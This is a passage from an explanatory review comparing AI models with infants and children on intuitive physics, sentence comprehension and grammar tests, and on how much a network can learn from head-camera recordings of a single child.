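If anything, the comparison favored the models. On the main set, Bordes and colleagues counted each model's best run, often out of about a dozen. The video models compared two matched clips, while people judged one clip at a time. Limited memory probably explains part of the drop, since these video models process only a few seconds at a time, but it may not be the only cause, because most of the vision-language models got worse when given more frames. The people tested were adults, so the scores don't show how an infant would cope with a moving camera.

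Two tests from 2026 included newer commercial models, though both required more than infants are known to expect. *PhysMind* (2026) used pairs of scenes in which objects start from the same positions but differ in a hidden property such as friction, so that the outcomes differ. A model has to predict both outcomes correctly. GPT-5.5 did so for 22.4% of pairs, about the same as the 22.9% expected from guessing. Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, asked models to match what they saw with what they heard. In November, Gemini-4 Argon averaged 65.3% on the simpler scenarios, where people scored between 84% and 99%. Commercial models were thus still clearly weak at physical prediction late in 2026, when the best of them could solve most BabyVision puzzles with code.

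### Other early knowledge

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested 230 vision-language models on 1,503 questions about 12 abilities, ordered by when children develop them. In a typical question about object permanence, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and moves the cups around, and the model has to say where the ball is. People scored 88% on object permanence, OpenAI's o1 scored 57%, and the best open model in the published table scored 74%. On questions about what someone else can see, people scored 92% and o1 scored 55%. On tool use, which develops later, o1 scored 98% and people scored 92%.

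Larger models were better at the later abilities, but size helped much less with most of the early ones. To check whether correct answers reflected understanding, the team kept the wording of 45 questions but altered them so that the correct answer was reversed. For example, a picture of a bridge that only seems to narrow with distance could be replaced by one of a bridge that really does narrow. Some models did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions, which suggests that they were relying on what such pictures usually show. Vo and colleagues found the same reliance when models miscounted the legs of animals in altered pictures.

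The scores are only loosely related to the infant knowledge behind these questions. Li and colleagues compared the models with adults, not infants, who couldn't have read the questions. Describing the relevant concept in the prompt raised accuracy by more than 6%, so the models had some knowledge that they didn't use without the description. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Video generators

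A video generator's predictions are visible in the videos it produces. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 generators the first half of an animation, stopping at a moment such as when balls roll into a tunnel, and had people compare the continuations. In the video from Google's Gemini Omni Flash, three balls went into a tunnel and four came out. In another clip, a turntable carries a cup with a ball under it from the front to the back. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 showed the table turning correctly, but then showed the wrong cup being lifted, the one now at the front.

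The raters only chose the better of two clips, so the study doesn't show how often any generator was right. Gemini Omni Flash was at a disadvantage because it edits existing footage frame by frame and isn't designed to continue it. A model the researchers trained on 1.5 million similar animations came third, ahead of most commercial systems. Those animations came from the same 150 scene designs as the test, so the model may not do as well in unfamiliar scenes.

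In the Physics-IQ Verified benchmark, video generators continue films of real experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. Researchers filmed every experiment twice to measure how much real outcomes vary. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) corrected more than half of the samples in an earlier version of the benchmark. In September 2026 the best of 17 models scored 45.5%, according to *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), the paper that introduced that model.

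Automatic scoring is less trustworthy here. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) gives OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 at least 0.95 for showing the right objects but just under 0.7 for physics. However, its automatic scores matched human ratings less well for physics than for actions. In *PhyGround* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave full marks to the shadows in a clip of a frisbee, while people gave them the lowest mark because the shadow didn't follow the frisbee's path.

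### Does a larger error mean understanding?

A model's error may be larger on an impossible clip for reasons unrelated to the impossible event. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, began with films of magic tricks in which an object leaves a closed hand. V-JEPA 2's error rose and fell with the amount of movement, not with the moments that surprised people.

They then tested the predictor directly. A ball rolls, and from a certain frame on the software hides the strip that contains its path. If the model still represents the ball, its prediction for that strip should be closer to the encoder's output for a scene with the ball than for one without it. For one version of V-JEPA 2, this was true in 92% of scenes for the first quarter of a second and in none for the next quarter-second. With a stationary ball, it was true in 41% of scenes on average. The same version scored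 84.2% on IntPhys.

The encoder didn't cause the failure. When a box closed over the ball, a simple readout of the encoder's numbers for the box nearly always showed whether the ball was inside. The predictor made little use of this information, much as the language part of a vision-language model can fail to use what its encoder supplies. The predictions still contained some trace of the ball, and when the software also hid most of the rest of the picture, as in training, this version kept track of a moving ball for about a second. Extra training on ordinary video also lengthened this time, so the weakness isn't inherent in the method.

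Further training also revealed a problem with the IntPhys score, which can rise even when a model is trained on objects that do not move continuously. After brief training on animations in which balls enter boxes, the predictor always expected the ball to be in the box, and its IntPhys score rose to 93.3%. But the score also rose, to 88.7%, after training on animations in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame.

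Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, counted the error only at the place and time of the impossible event. A V-JEPA model trained on recordings from children's head cameras scored about 80% on continuity with error counted over the whole picture, but only 54% by this stricter measure. A larger model, trained on far more video, did better by the stricter measure, rising from about 68% to 73%. For a third model, the two measures gave different results on 28.7% of pairs, but that model was right less than half the time on either measure, and much of the difference may therefore be noise.

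Looking inside a model can also mislead. Physical properties are easier to read from a video generator's internal numbers than from its output, so some researchers believe that these generators "know more than they show". In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) objects that a generator computes its output from those same numbers, so the comparison may only measure how easy each is to read. In models that generate human movement, the internal numbers lost almost all of their advantage for balance and flight once he had tuned every readout equally well.

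Similar doubts apply to infants. Total looking time, like the error over a whole clip, reflects everything that happens in a scene, so novelty or movement can increase it. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* says the reasons for longer looking are still "hotly debated". Anyone who dismisses V-JEPA's 98% because something simpler than understanding could produce it should be equally cautious about inferring understanding from how long a 3.5-month-old looks at a drawbridge. Like V-JEPA 2, nine-month-olds who search in the wrong place fail to use information that another measure suggests they have.

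The evidence for children gets stronger with age, though, because different measures begin to agree. Infants who look longer when a hidden object vanishes go on to reach for hidden objects, and eventually to search for them in the right place. V-JEPA 2 scored well on IntPhys, but a second measure contradicted that result, showing that the model lost track of the ball within half a second. The doubt is therefore serious for video models and for infants a few months old, but it hardly affects the claim that a three-year-old knows the ball is still behind the sofa.

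## Do language models understand simple sentences as well as children?

From about the age of two, children can show what they know by following instructions and answering questions, so researchers no longer have to rely on how long a child looks at something. In 2023, most language models did badly on simple questions about who did what to whom. By the end of 2025, the best models answered the same questions more accurately than adults, so there is little reason to think that children would still do better. Whether a system that learns from text can know what the words refer to is a separate question that is still disputed.

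### What the tests ask of children

In a common test, a child hears a sentence such as "The dog is chased by the cat" and picks the matching picture out of four. One of the wrong pictures shows the dog chasing the cat. A child who knows the words but not the grammar can rule out the pictures of other animals or actions, but has to guess between the remaining two. In other tests, the child uses toys to act out an instruction, such as "Make the horse kick the cow", or answers a question, such as "Who got chased?" Acting out leaves less room for lucky guesses than choosing a picture, but the child has to remember the sentence while handling the toys.

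Most English-speaking children understand "not" in sentences like "The ball is not in the bucket" between the ages of two and three. They understand "the dog that chased the cat" at about three or four, but often need until five or six for "the dog that the cat chased", where the animal named first is the one being chased. They understand passives with action verbs, such as "The dog was kicked by the horse", at about four or five, and often understand passives with verbs such as "seen" or "liked" a few years later. These ages are rough. Children can show understanding a year or more earlier when the task is simpler, and they tend to master passives earlier if their language uses them often.

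Small children also find it hard to give up a first interpretation. In an experiment by the psychologist John Trueswell and his colleagues, five-year-olds saw a toy frog on a napkin, an empty napkin and a box, and heard "Put the frog on the napkin in the box". Many moved the frog to the empty napkin, because they took "on the napkin" to be the destination. Adults rarely did this.

Most studies of language models have compared them with adults. A model that beats adults on a test would probably beat small children too, but that is an inference unless children took the test as well.

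### Who kissed whom

In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) put 40 yes-or-no questions about short texts to seven models and 400 adults. One text was "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question was whether Mary had deceived Lucy. The texts named three or five people and used common verbs and no pronouns or negations. Each model received every question six times, three times with no limit on answer length and three times with an instruction to answer in one word. Each adult answered half of the questions three times.

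Adults answered correctly about 90% of the time. ChatGPT-4 scored 83%, and Llama 2 and Falcon, whose weights are downloadable, both scored 66%. The other four models, including Google's Bard and Gemini, did no better than chance.

The researchers also measured how often a respondent gave the same answer all three times. Random yes-or-no answers would be the same all three times on 25% of the questions. The models ranged from 66% for Bard to 83% for Falcon, so their answers were far from random, but people were more consistent. Gemini gave the same answer all three times on 80% of the questions, but that answer was often wrong.

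Dentella and colleagues conclude that models may lack a mechanism for combining word meanings according to grammar, and point out that even 18-month-olds seem to grasp some complex grammatical relations. ChatGPT-4's score of 83% is hard to reconcile with this conclusion, because a model without such a mechanism should not score that high. The finding that models performed at chance comes from averaging seven very different systems.

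The questions are also harder than they look. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, note that 40% of the questions concern actions that people usually return, such as kissing and hugging. In one text, Steve hugs Molly and Molly kisses Donna, and the question is whether Molly was kissed. The expected answer is no, but a reader may assume that Donna kissed her back. Adults, Bard and Gemini all made more mistakes on these questions than on the others.

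Rakshit and colleagues gave the questions to 120 more adults. Half saw the text and the question together, while the other half saw the question only after the text had disappeared.

| Respondent | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Adults, original study | about 90 |
| Adults, text and question together | 85.2 |
| Adults, question after the text | 73.0 |
| Llama 2 | 66 |
| Falcon | 66 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 83 |
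| o1-mini | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 |

The scores for Llama 2, Falcon and ChatGPT-4 are averages over short and long answers. Models generally did better with short ones, which probably explains why Rakshit and colleagues count Falcon among the models that beat the adults who could not reread the text. A child usually hears a sentence once, like those adults, while a model can refer back to it. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5, which Rakshit and colleagues tested in December 2025, beat both the adults who could reread the text and those who could not.

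Rakshit and colleagues believe that the human scores were lower than in the original study because that study inflated its average by counting two very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red. Dentella and colleagues state that they left these checks out. Even if they had counted them, checks that made up 5% of the answers would raise a score of 85.2% only to about 86%. Most of the difference must have another cause, perhaps that people in the original study saw each question three times.

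A second objection, to the scoring of the long answers, is stronger. Rakshit and colleagues had new judges assess all 840 of them. At least 80% of the judges disagreed with the original mark on 245 answers, of which 191 had been marked wrong and 54 right. Correcting these marks would raise the models' average on long answers by about 16 percentage points. But for well over a third of the answers, fewer than 80% of the judges agreed on a mark, so long answers are a poor basis for any exact score.

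The questions are online, so GPT-5 and o1-mini may have been trained on them. Llama 2 was right only 66% of the time when it wrote out its answers. But when Rakshit and colleagues compared the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No" after each question, the right answer had the higher probability every time. Training on the questions is less likely to explain this result, because Meta released Llama 2 several months before Dentella and colleagues tested it.

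### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

An earlier dispute about grammar centered on the same difference. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 ten times whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. Half were, and the models were right 57% of the time. They strongly tended to answer yes. The newer version of GPT-3 answered yes in 89.1% of cases and was right in 55.6%, which implies that it accepted about 95% of the correct sentences and over 80% of the incorrect ones. The 80 adults in the study were much better at rejecting incorrect sentences.

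Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the two GPT-3 models. They gave each sentence a partner that differed only in the grammatical feature under test. Then, instead of asking the models anything, they compared the probabilities of the two sentences. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the sentence:

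P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

Surprisal is −log P(sentence), so a less probable sentence has a higher surprisal. A model that has learned the rule should assign the lower surprisal to the correct sentence in each pair. This happened for nearly all pairs except those with nested clauses, where people were also right only 47.1% of the time. The differences in surprisal also tracked which sentences people accepted.

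Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) object in *Reply to Hu et al* that people had judged single sentences, while the models only had to rank the two sentences in a pair. They looked for a surprisal cut-off that would separate correct from incorrect sentences without using the pairs. The best cut-offs classified only 60% and 58% of the sentences correctly for the two models, about the same as when the models were asked directly.

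We would expect both results if a sentence's probability depends on its grammar and many other factors. Each word adds to the surprisal, and rare words add a lot. The values below are invented.

| Sentence | Correct? | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The keys are on the table | Yes | 30 |
| The keys is on the table | No | 37 |
| The curator's keys are in a lacquered box | Yes | 62 |
| The curator's keys is in a lacquered box | No | 70 |

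Within each pair, the correct sentence has the lower surprisal. But any surprisal cut-off that accepts the correct sentence about the curator also accepts "The keys is on the table", so no cut-off classifies all four sentences correctly. Comparing sentences within a pair removes the effects of length and vocabulary and leaves the effect of the verb.

The paired test is therefore good evidence that these models had learned the rules, but it doesn't show that they could use them to answer a question. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, argue that a probability is a number that people have to interpret, not linguistic behaviour. In their first paper, they also warn that if every test a model fails can be declared unsuitable, nobody could refute the claim that models know grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), however, calls explicit judgements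 an unreliable method that may underestimate what models know. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* draws on the distinction between performance on a task and the underlying competence, which a badly chosen task can hide.

Research on children supports the use of indirect measures, because researchers don't ask toddlers whether a sentence is grammatical. In some experiments, they play toddlers passages with and without a grammatical error and measure which they listen to for longer. This is much closer to comparing a language model's surprisal on two sentences than to asking it whether one sentence is grammatical. Listening time and surprisal deserve similar trust as evidence, as do looking time and prediction error.

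Newer models have made the choice of measure less important. Hu and colleagues also gave four models exactly the instructions that people had received, including the two keys to choose from. The GPT-3 models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 beat people. Leivada and colleagues found at least one reply that counted as correct although the model had completed the sentence instead of judging it, but they don't say how many there were. When they tested ChatGPT-4 themselves on the four kinds of sentence that had been hardest for earlier models, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 76% for people. People still did better on the incorrect sentences and changed their answers slightly less often.

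A perfect score may not be desirable here, since ordinary speakers disagree with linguists about what is correct. In Hu and colleagues' analysis, 43% of people accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the answer key counts as an error. Rakshit and colleagues asked people to rate seven sentences that linguists use as examples, and the average rating contradicted the linguists' verdict on six of them. GPT-5.1's answers matched the linguists' verdicts on five of the seven when it was prompted to answer as an expert in the relevant theory.

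### Sentences that mislead adults

Perfect scores on 40 published questions could reflect memory, so it is useful to test models on new sentences. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested adults and 31 models on seven difficult sentence types, using sentences mostly written for the study. Some have nested clauses, such as "The boy that the cat the dog scared liked laughed", which is followed by a question about whom the dog scared. Others are garden-path sentences, which initially suggest a wrong reading, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods".

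Adults answered 28.3% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 scored 65.6% with little reasoning and 88.9% with more. On sentences with nested clauses, it scored 98%, compared with 32.3% for adults. Extra reasoning made almost no difference on these sentences, but it raised GPT-5's accuracy on garden-path sentences from 47% to nearly 90%. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that nested clauses mainly strain memory, which models have plenty of, while garden-path sentences require the reader to discard an interpretation. Five-year-olds who move the frog to the wrong napkin also have trouble discarding an interpretation.

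The conditions were much harder for people than for models. People saw the words one at a time, for 0.4 seconds each, and any question they didn't answer within five seconds counted as wrong. Some expected answers are also debatable. After the sentence about the deer, the question is whether the man hunted the deer, and the expected answer is no. The sentence doesn't say what he hunted, but a reader could reasonably guess that it was the deer. Human accuracy on sentences of this kind was only 13.3%, and some of the errors may be such guesses rather than misreadings.

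So the adult scores understate what people can understand when they have time, and they can't be used to measure the size of the models' lead. But GPT-5's accuracy on sentences with nested clauses is close to perfect, and these sentences are more complicated than any that children usually get in comprehension tests. For written questions about who did what to whom, the gap in accuracy has closed.

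There may be exceptions. People rely heavily on what is plausible, which is why most of them misread "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Literally, it means that one can ignore all head injuries. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) reports that people succeed in using plausibility as a form of commonsense reasoning, while language models fail. That could be a real weakness of models, but the fact that people in general succeed doesn't show that small children would.

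### Similar scores and similar mistakes

A model may score as well as a six-year-old but misunderstand different sentences. DevBench, a 2024 benchmark by some of the researchers behind LEVANTE-bench, examined this with seven tasks on vocabulary, grammar and word meaning, using answers from children and adults for comparison. Small children know fewer words than adults and get distracted more easily, so a model that learned language as they do should also make their mistakes. DevBench therefore compares how often models and people choose each option, as well as how many answers are right.

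Suppose that children hear "The dog is chased by the cat" and choose among four pictures, and that two models choose the right picture exactly as often as the children do.

| Picture | Children | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat chases dog (right) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Dog chases cat | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Cat and dog asleep | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| Cat chases horse | 3% | 5% | 10% |

Model A, like the children, mostly goes wrong by reversing the roles, while Model B's errors are spread evenly. To express this as a number, Tan and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence in LEVANTE-bench, with a method similar to DevBench's. If d is the children's share for each picture and m is the model's, then

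divergence = sum of d × ln(d/m) over all the pictures

This gives 0.01 for Model A and 0.14 for Model B, where 0 would mean identical distributions.

In DevBench, models that were more accurate on a task also tended to answer more like people. DevBench also followed one model, OpenCLIP, through its training and found that its answers gradually became more like those of adults. As in LEVANTE-bench, weaker models sometimes made mistakes similar to those of less able children.

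This kind of resemblance is weaker evidence of a shared way of understanding than it may seem, because the measure includes the right answers. If able children and large models both choose the right picture nearly every time, their distributions match even if their few mistakes are very different. The measure can also exaggerate a difference. Tan and colleagues replace a share of zero with a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero. In the example above, a model that always chose the right picture would have a divergence of about 7.5, far more than Model B, because it made none of the children's mistakes. Error consistency, the measure used for distorted pictures, at least corrects for chance agreement.

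### Can text alone supply meaning?

Answering questions about who did what to whom does not require knowing what the verb means. Anyone told that "Anna blicked Ben" can say that Ben was blicked. High scores on such questions show that a model can use the relations between words, but not that it can connect the word "kiss" to the act of kissing.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't make this connection, because meaning links words to something outside language. They imagined a clever octopus that taps the undersea cable between two people stranded on different islands. It learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of the people. It handles small talk well, but then a bear attacks the other person, who asks for help making a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across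 a bear or a stick, so it has no basis for a useful answer.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) gives a mathematical version of the argument. A learner can use assertions in text, such as a line of code stating that two expressions are equal, to work out which expressions mean the same thing. This works if each expression always has the same value. If the value can change with the context, as with "here" or "she", there may be no general procedure for working it out from text. The proof concerns formal languages and what is possible in every case, so it doesn't establish how much a model can learn from ordinary writing, which is full of clues about context.

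Current models' sensible advice about bears is weak evidence of understanding, because people have written a great deal about bears. Novel situations are a better test. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick published such a test of language models trained only on text. They drew simple grids in text characters, gave the models a few examples of what "left" meant in them, and then tested related words such as "right". The largest version of GPT-3 could often apply words it had not been shown in the grids, while smaller models struggled. It had apparently learned from text how direction words relate to each other, so a few examples were enough to connect the whole set to a new scene, though the scene was itself made of text.

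Another reply is that most leading models now also learn from images, so the argument about text alone no longer applies to them directly. A model that matches "a cat chasing a dog" to the right picture has connected the words to something other than words. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* accepts that images add some understanding but calls it shallow, reserving "deep" for humanlike understanding. The distinction is partly a matter of definition, though the paper treats understanding as something that comes in degrees and that behaviour can reveal.

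The experiments on vision support a more specific version of the worry. An encoder trained on captions may barely represent which way a dog is facing, and a model may fail to use what its encoder does represent. In either case, the model's words are connected to the world, but only weakly. The strength of the connection can vary from word to word, so it makes more sense to test "left", "behind" or "taut" separately than to ask whether a model understands language.

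Children learn many words with other people, when the things the words refer to are present. When a parent says "not that one, the other one", a child can follow the parent's gaze or pointing finger, try one of the objects and see how the parent reacts. The written questions on which models now beat adults don't test the use of such cues and reactions, and neither does choosing a picture for a finished sentence. These scores therefore don't show whether a model or a small child would do better in a live conversation with someone about things they can both see.

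## How much can a network learn from the experience of one child?

A toddler learns what words refer to from a few people in a few homes, while a large model trains on text and images from millions of sources. Researchers have tried to compare these amounts of experience by counting words, images or bytes, but different counts give different answers about which learner gets more. A more direct test is to train networks on what children have seen and heard. Networks trained on recordings from children's head cameras have learned a good deal about motion, depth and the outlines of objects, but very little about what words refer to. Other networks, trained on text with about as many words as a teenager has heard, do almost as well on grammar as models trained on trillions of words.

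### Counting words, images and bytes

Day-long recordings of American families suggest that children hear between two and seven million words a year, or 10 to 35 million by the age of five. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. In English a token averages about three-quarters of a word, which gives

36 trillion × 0.75 = 27 trillion words

Such a model has been trained on at least 770,000 words for every word a five-year-old has heard. The ratio has grown quickly. In 2023 the psychologist Michael Frank put it at between 10,000 and 100,000. According to the website of BabyLM, a competition in data-efficient training, Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind, was trained on well over 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard. That figure counts each of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens as a word. Converting the tokens to words gives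 a ratio of about 10,500, if the 13-year-old has heard 100 million words.

For images, Huber and colleagues started from the time children spend awake. Their figures for a five-year-old imply an average of about 12.9 waking hours a day:

12.9 hours × 3,600 seconds × 365 days × 5 years = 85 million seconds

It is hard to decide how often a child sees a new image. A child's eyes at this age settle on a new spot about 2.56 times a second, so counting each of these fixations gives 217 million images. But the view of a kitchen, for example, hardly changes from one fixation to the next. Counting one image per second gives 85 million, one every eight seconds gives 11 million, and one a minute gives 1.4 million.

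A network's images are also hard to count, because training usually goes through the same pictures several times. A network that makes 90 passes through the 1.28 million pictures of ImageNet processes 115 million images, more than a five-year-old has seen at one per second. SWAG, the network that did best on noisy pictures, made two passes through 3.6 billion pictures, or 7.2 billion images in all. That is about nine times the 779 million fixations of the 13- to 15-year-olds, who were roughly as robust. BiT-M was trained on only 14 million pictures, about as many as a child of six or seven has seen at one every eight seconds, and it was about as robust as a child of that age.

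The computer scientist Yann LeCun reversed the comparison in 2024 by counting bytes. He assumed that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that each of the two million nerve fibres leading from the eyes carries 10 bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 = 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each receives 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child has received over 50 times as much. LeCun later lowered the rate to about one byte per fibre per second and compared the child with a model trained on 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each. With these figures, the two amounts are nearly equal.

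| What is counted | Child | Model | Which gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 10 to 35 million by age five | 27 trillion (Qwen3) | Model, by 770,000 to 2.7 million times |
| Different images | 11 to 85 million by age five | 3.6 billion (SWAG) | Model, by about 40 to 330 times |
| Bytes, LeCun's first estimate | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ by age four | 2 × 10¹³ (text only) | Child, by nearly 60 times |
| Bytes, LeCun's later estimate | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ by age four | 9 × 10¹³ (text only) | Child, by about 1.3 times |

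The counts disagree mainly because a byte from the eyes usually carries much less new information than a byte of text. At LeCun's first rate, a child who stares at a wall for 20 minutes receives 24 gigabytes, roughly as much as all the text of the English Wikipedia. LeCun replies that repetition is useful because a self-supervised learner needs regularities to predict. That may be right, but it means that the number of bytes a learner could receive doesn't measure how much there is to learn.

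His comparison is also between a child's visual input and a model's text. At 224 by 224 pixels and three bytes per pixel, SWAG's 3.6 billion pictures contain about 5 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which lies between his two estimates for the child. Measured in bytes, then, neither the child nor SWAG clearly has more visual data. For language, the number of words is a more useful measure, and a child has had far fewer words than a language model.

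### What head cameras record

These counts don't measure what a network could learn from a child's own experience, so researchers have had infants wear small cameras on their heads. The SAYCam collection contains 478 hours from three infants, filmed for about two hours a week from 6 to 32 months of age. BabyView, which is still growing, had 868 hours from 34 children in its 2025 version. Most of the children were between five months and three years old, and about 100 hours come from a preschool. Even SAYCam covers less than 2% of its infants' waking time during the months of filming.

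In a 2024 study in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of recordings from one SAYCam child. They paired about 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly the parents', and trained a network on them much as CLIP was trained, with the utterances in place of captions. To test the network, they gave it a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's recordings, and it had to pick the frame that showed a ball.

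The child-trained network was right 61.6% of the time on 22 common categories, where guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 66.7%. On photographs of single objects from outside the recordings, the child-trained network scored 34.7%. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, that is a fall from 0.49 to 0.13. The network had learned to connect words to things in this child's surroundings, but little of that learning carried over to other objects of the same kinds, such as unfamiliar balls and chairs.

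In a 2024 study, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained self-supervised networks on about 200 hours of video from one child, without the speech, then used labelled pictures to test how useful the networks' features were. On average, the best network reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. Recordings from the other two children gave very similar results. Networks trained to generate pictures could fill in the rough outline and colour of a partly hidden object, but not its finer details.

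In 2021, Orhan estimated that a network would need on the order of a million years of video to recognise objects as well as people do. In 2023, his estimate was 20,000 hours. In the earlier work he had increased only the amount of video, while in the later work he also increased the size of the network and the resolution of the images. The largest network he trained had 633 million weights and received about 5,000 hours of video at 476 by 476 pixels. He estimated from the trend that a network with 2.5 billion weights, trained on 20,000 hours at 952 by 952 pixels, would reach roughly human accuracy on ImageNet.

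Orhan describes 20,000 hours as 2.3 years, which assumes that a child never sleeps. At 12.9 waking hours a day it is 4.2 years, about the age of the youngest children in Huber and colleagues' study. The estimate extends the trend by a factor of four in weights, hours and pixels at once, and the trend may not continue that far. It also assumes some extra training on labelled photographs. Still, the difference between his two answers shows that the amount of data a learner needs now is a poor predictor of how much a better-designed version would need.

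### Predicting the next glimpse

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network to predict one video frame from another. The network receives a complete frame and a random tenth of the patches (about 102 of 1,024) from a second frame 150 to 450 milliseconds later. It predicts the remaining patches, and training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and real pixels.

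This uneven split encourages the network to treat appearance and motion separately. The complete frame shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the second frame are mainly useful for working out how the camera and the objects have moved. In a test of this idea, revealing ten patches reduced the error on the hidden parts of the second frame by 65%.

Aw and colleagues do not train the network further for any task. They alter its input slightly and compare the two predictions:

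answer = difference between the prediction for the altered input and the prediction for the original

To follow a dog's ear, for example, the software paints a white dot on the ear in the first frame. The network predicts the second frame once with the dot and once without it, and the predictions differ most where the dot has ended up. If the dot has gone from pixel 100 to pixel 112, the ear has moved 12 pixels to the right. The other tasks build on this method:

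- **Depth.** The software follows a point from a left-eye view to a right-eye view taken at the same instant. Nearer points shift more, so a cup that shifts 20 pixels is closer than a chair that shifts five.
- **Outlines.** The software moves one patch of an object, such as the handle of a cup, about 30 pixels in the second frame. The network predicts that the rest of the cup moves too, while the table stays still. The pixels that move together form the outline.
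- **Contact between objects.** The software reveals where a hand has moved to, and the network predicts what happens to the things the hand touched.

The main version of the network trained on the 868 hours of BabyView, which the researchers equate with about three months of waking life. Another trained on 132 hours from a single child aged 9 to 30 months and did about as well on most tasks. A third received that child's recordings once, in order of age, with clips shuffled only within short periods such as a day. It also did about as well, although networks often lose what they learned earlier when data arrives in order.

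The table gives results, as percentages, for the version with a billion weights. The specialised systems learned from examples made for the task.

| Task | Trained on BabyView | Trained on 7,000 hours of more varied video | Best specialised system | Best rival trained on BabyView |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a point between two frames | 65.0 | 74.0 | 62.5 | 34.9 |
| Judging which of two points is farther | 89.3 | 96.1 | 100 | 72.8 |
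| Outlining objects (overlap with the true outline) | 50.0 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 48.4 |
| Predicting the result of a hand's movement | 95 | 100 | – | 37 |

The network followed points better than specialised systems limited to the same two frames, though a specialised system that could use the whole video scored 74.5%. It was less accurate than the best specialised systems at judging depth and outlining objects. A smaller version with 170 million weights did better on depth, at 94.2%, but the test has 103 image pairs, so the difference is five pairs. People scored 84.5%, but they worked from a single image, which makes the task harder.

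Two features of the comparison favour the new network. The best rival on the first three tasks was DINOv3, which learns from single images and has no method of its own for answering such questions, so Aw and colleagues had to add one that picks out the patches with the most similar numbers. When they gave DINOv3 sharper images, its overlap rose to 51.9%, slightly above the new network's. The new network's advantage over other learners is therefore large for motion and depth but doubtful for outlines.

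The test of hand movements is also lenient. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture, so the predicted object only has to move roughly the right way. On a stricter measure, the network scored 98% when an object moved as a whole and 83% to 84% when one object supported another.

These tests don't cover everything infants know. The network works with two frames less than half a second apart, so Aw and colleagues did not test whether it expects hidden objects to continue to exist. It also doesn't learn categories or words. It makes a single prediction, which becomes blurry when several outcomes are possible. No children took the tests, and the researchers used specialised systems as a stand-in for human performance. The results show that a few months of a child's visual experience contains enough information to learn several basic visual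 skills, but not that the network understands objects as a child does.

People also designed the procedures for getting answers from the network, which no engineer does for a child. When the researchers replaced these procedures with the simple matching they had used for DINOv3, the smaller version's accuracy at following points fell from 61.6% to 52.6%, and its overlap with true outlines fell from 49.6% to 41.7%. Hiding equal shares of both frames during training also made every result worse. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have built similar procedures into the brain, but they leave open whether children learn them instead.

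### When the words don't match the picture

Learning what words mean from such recordings is much harder, because parents often talk about things that the camera doesn't show. A father may ask "Where did you leave your shoes?" while his daughter is looking at a piece of toast. A network that pairs each utterance with the picture at that moment would connect "shoes" to toast.

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured how often speech describes what is in view. They used CLIP to calculate the similarity between each utterance and the frames from the same moment, then shuffled the utterances and repeated the calculation. If speech describes what is in view, the real pairs should be clearly more similar than the shuffled ones. They scored the difference between the two sets of similarities from 0, when the sets are indistinguishable, to 1, when they don't overlap. Captioned photographs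 scored 0.916, instructional videos 0.193 and BabyView 0.012. A different encoder, designed to handle video as well, raised BabyView's score only to 0.059.

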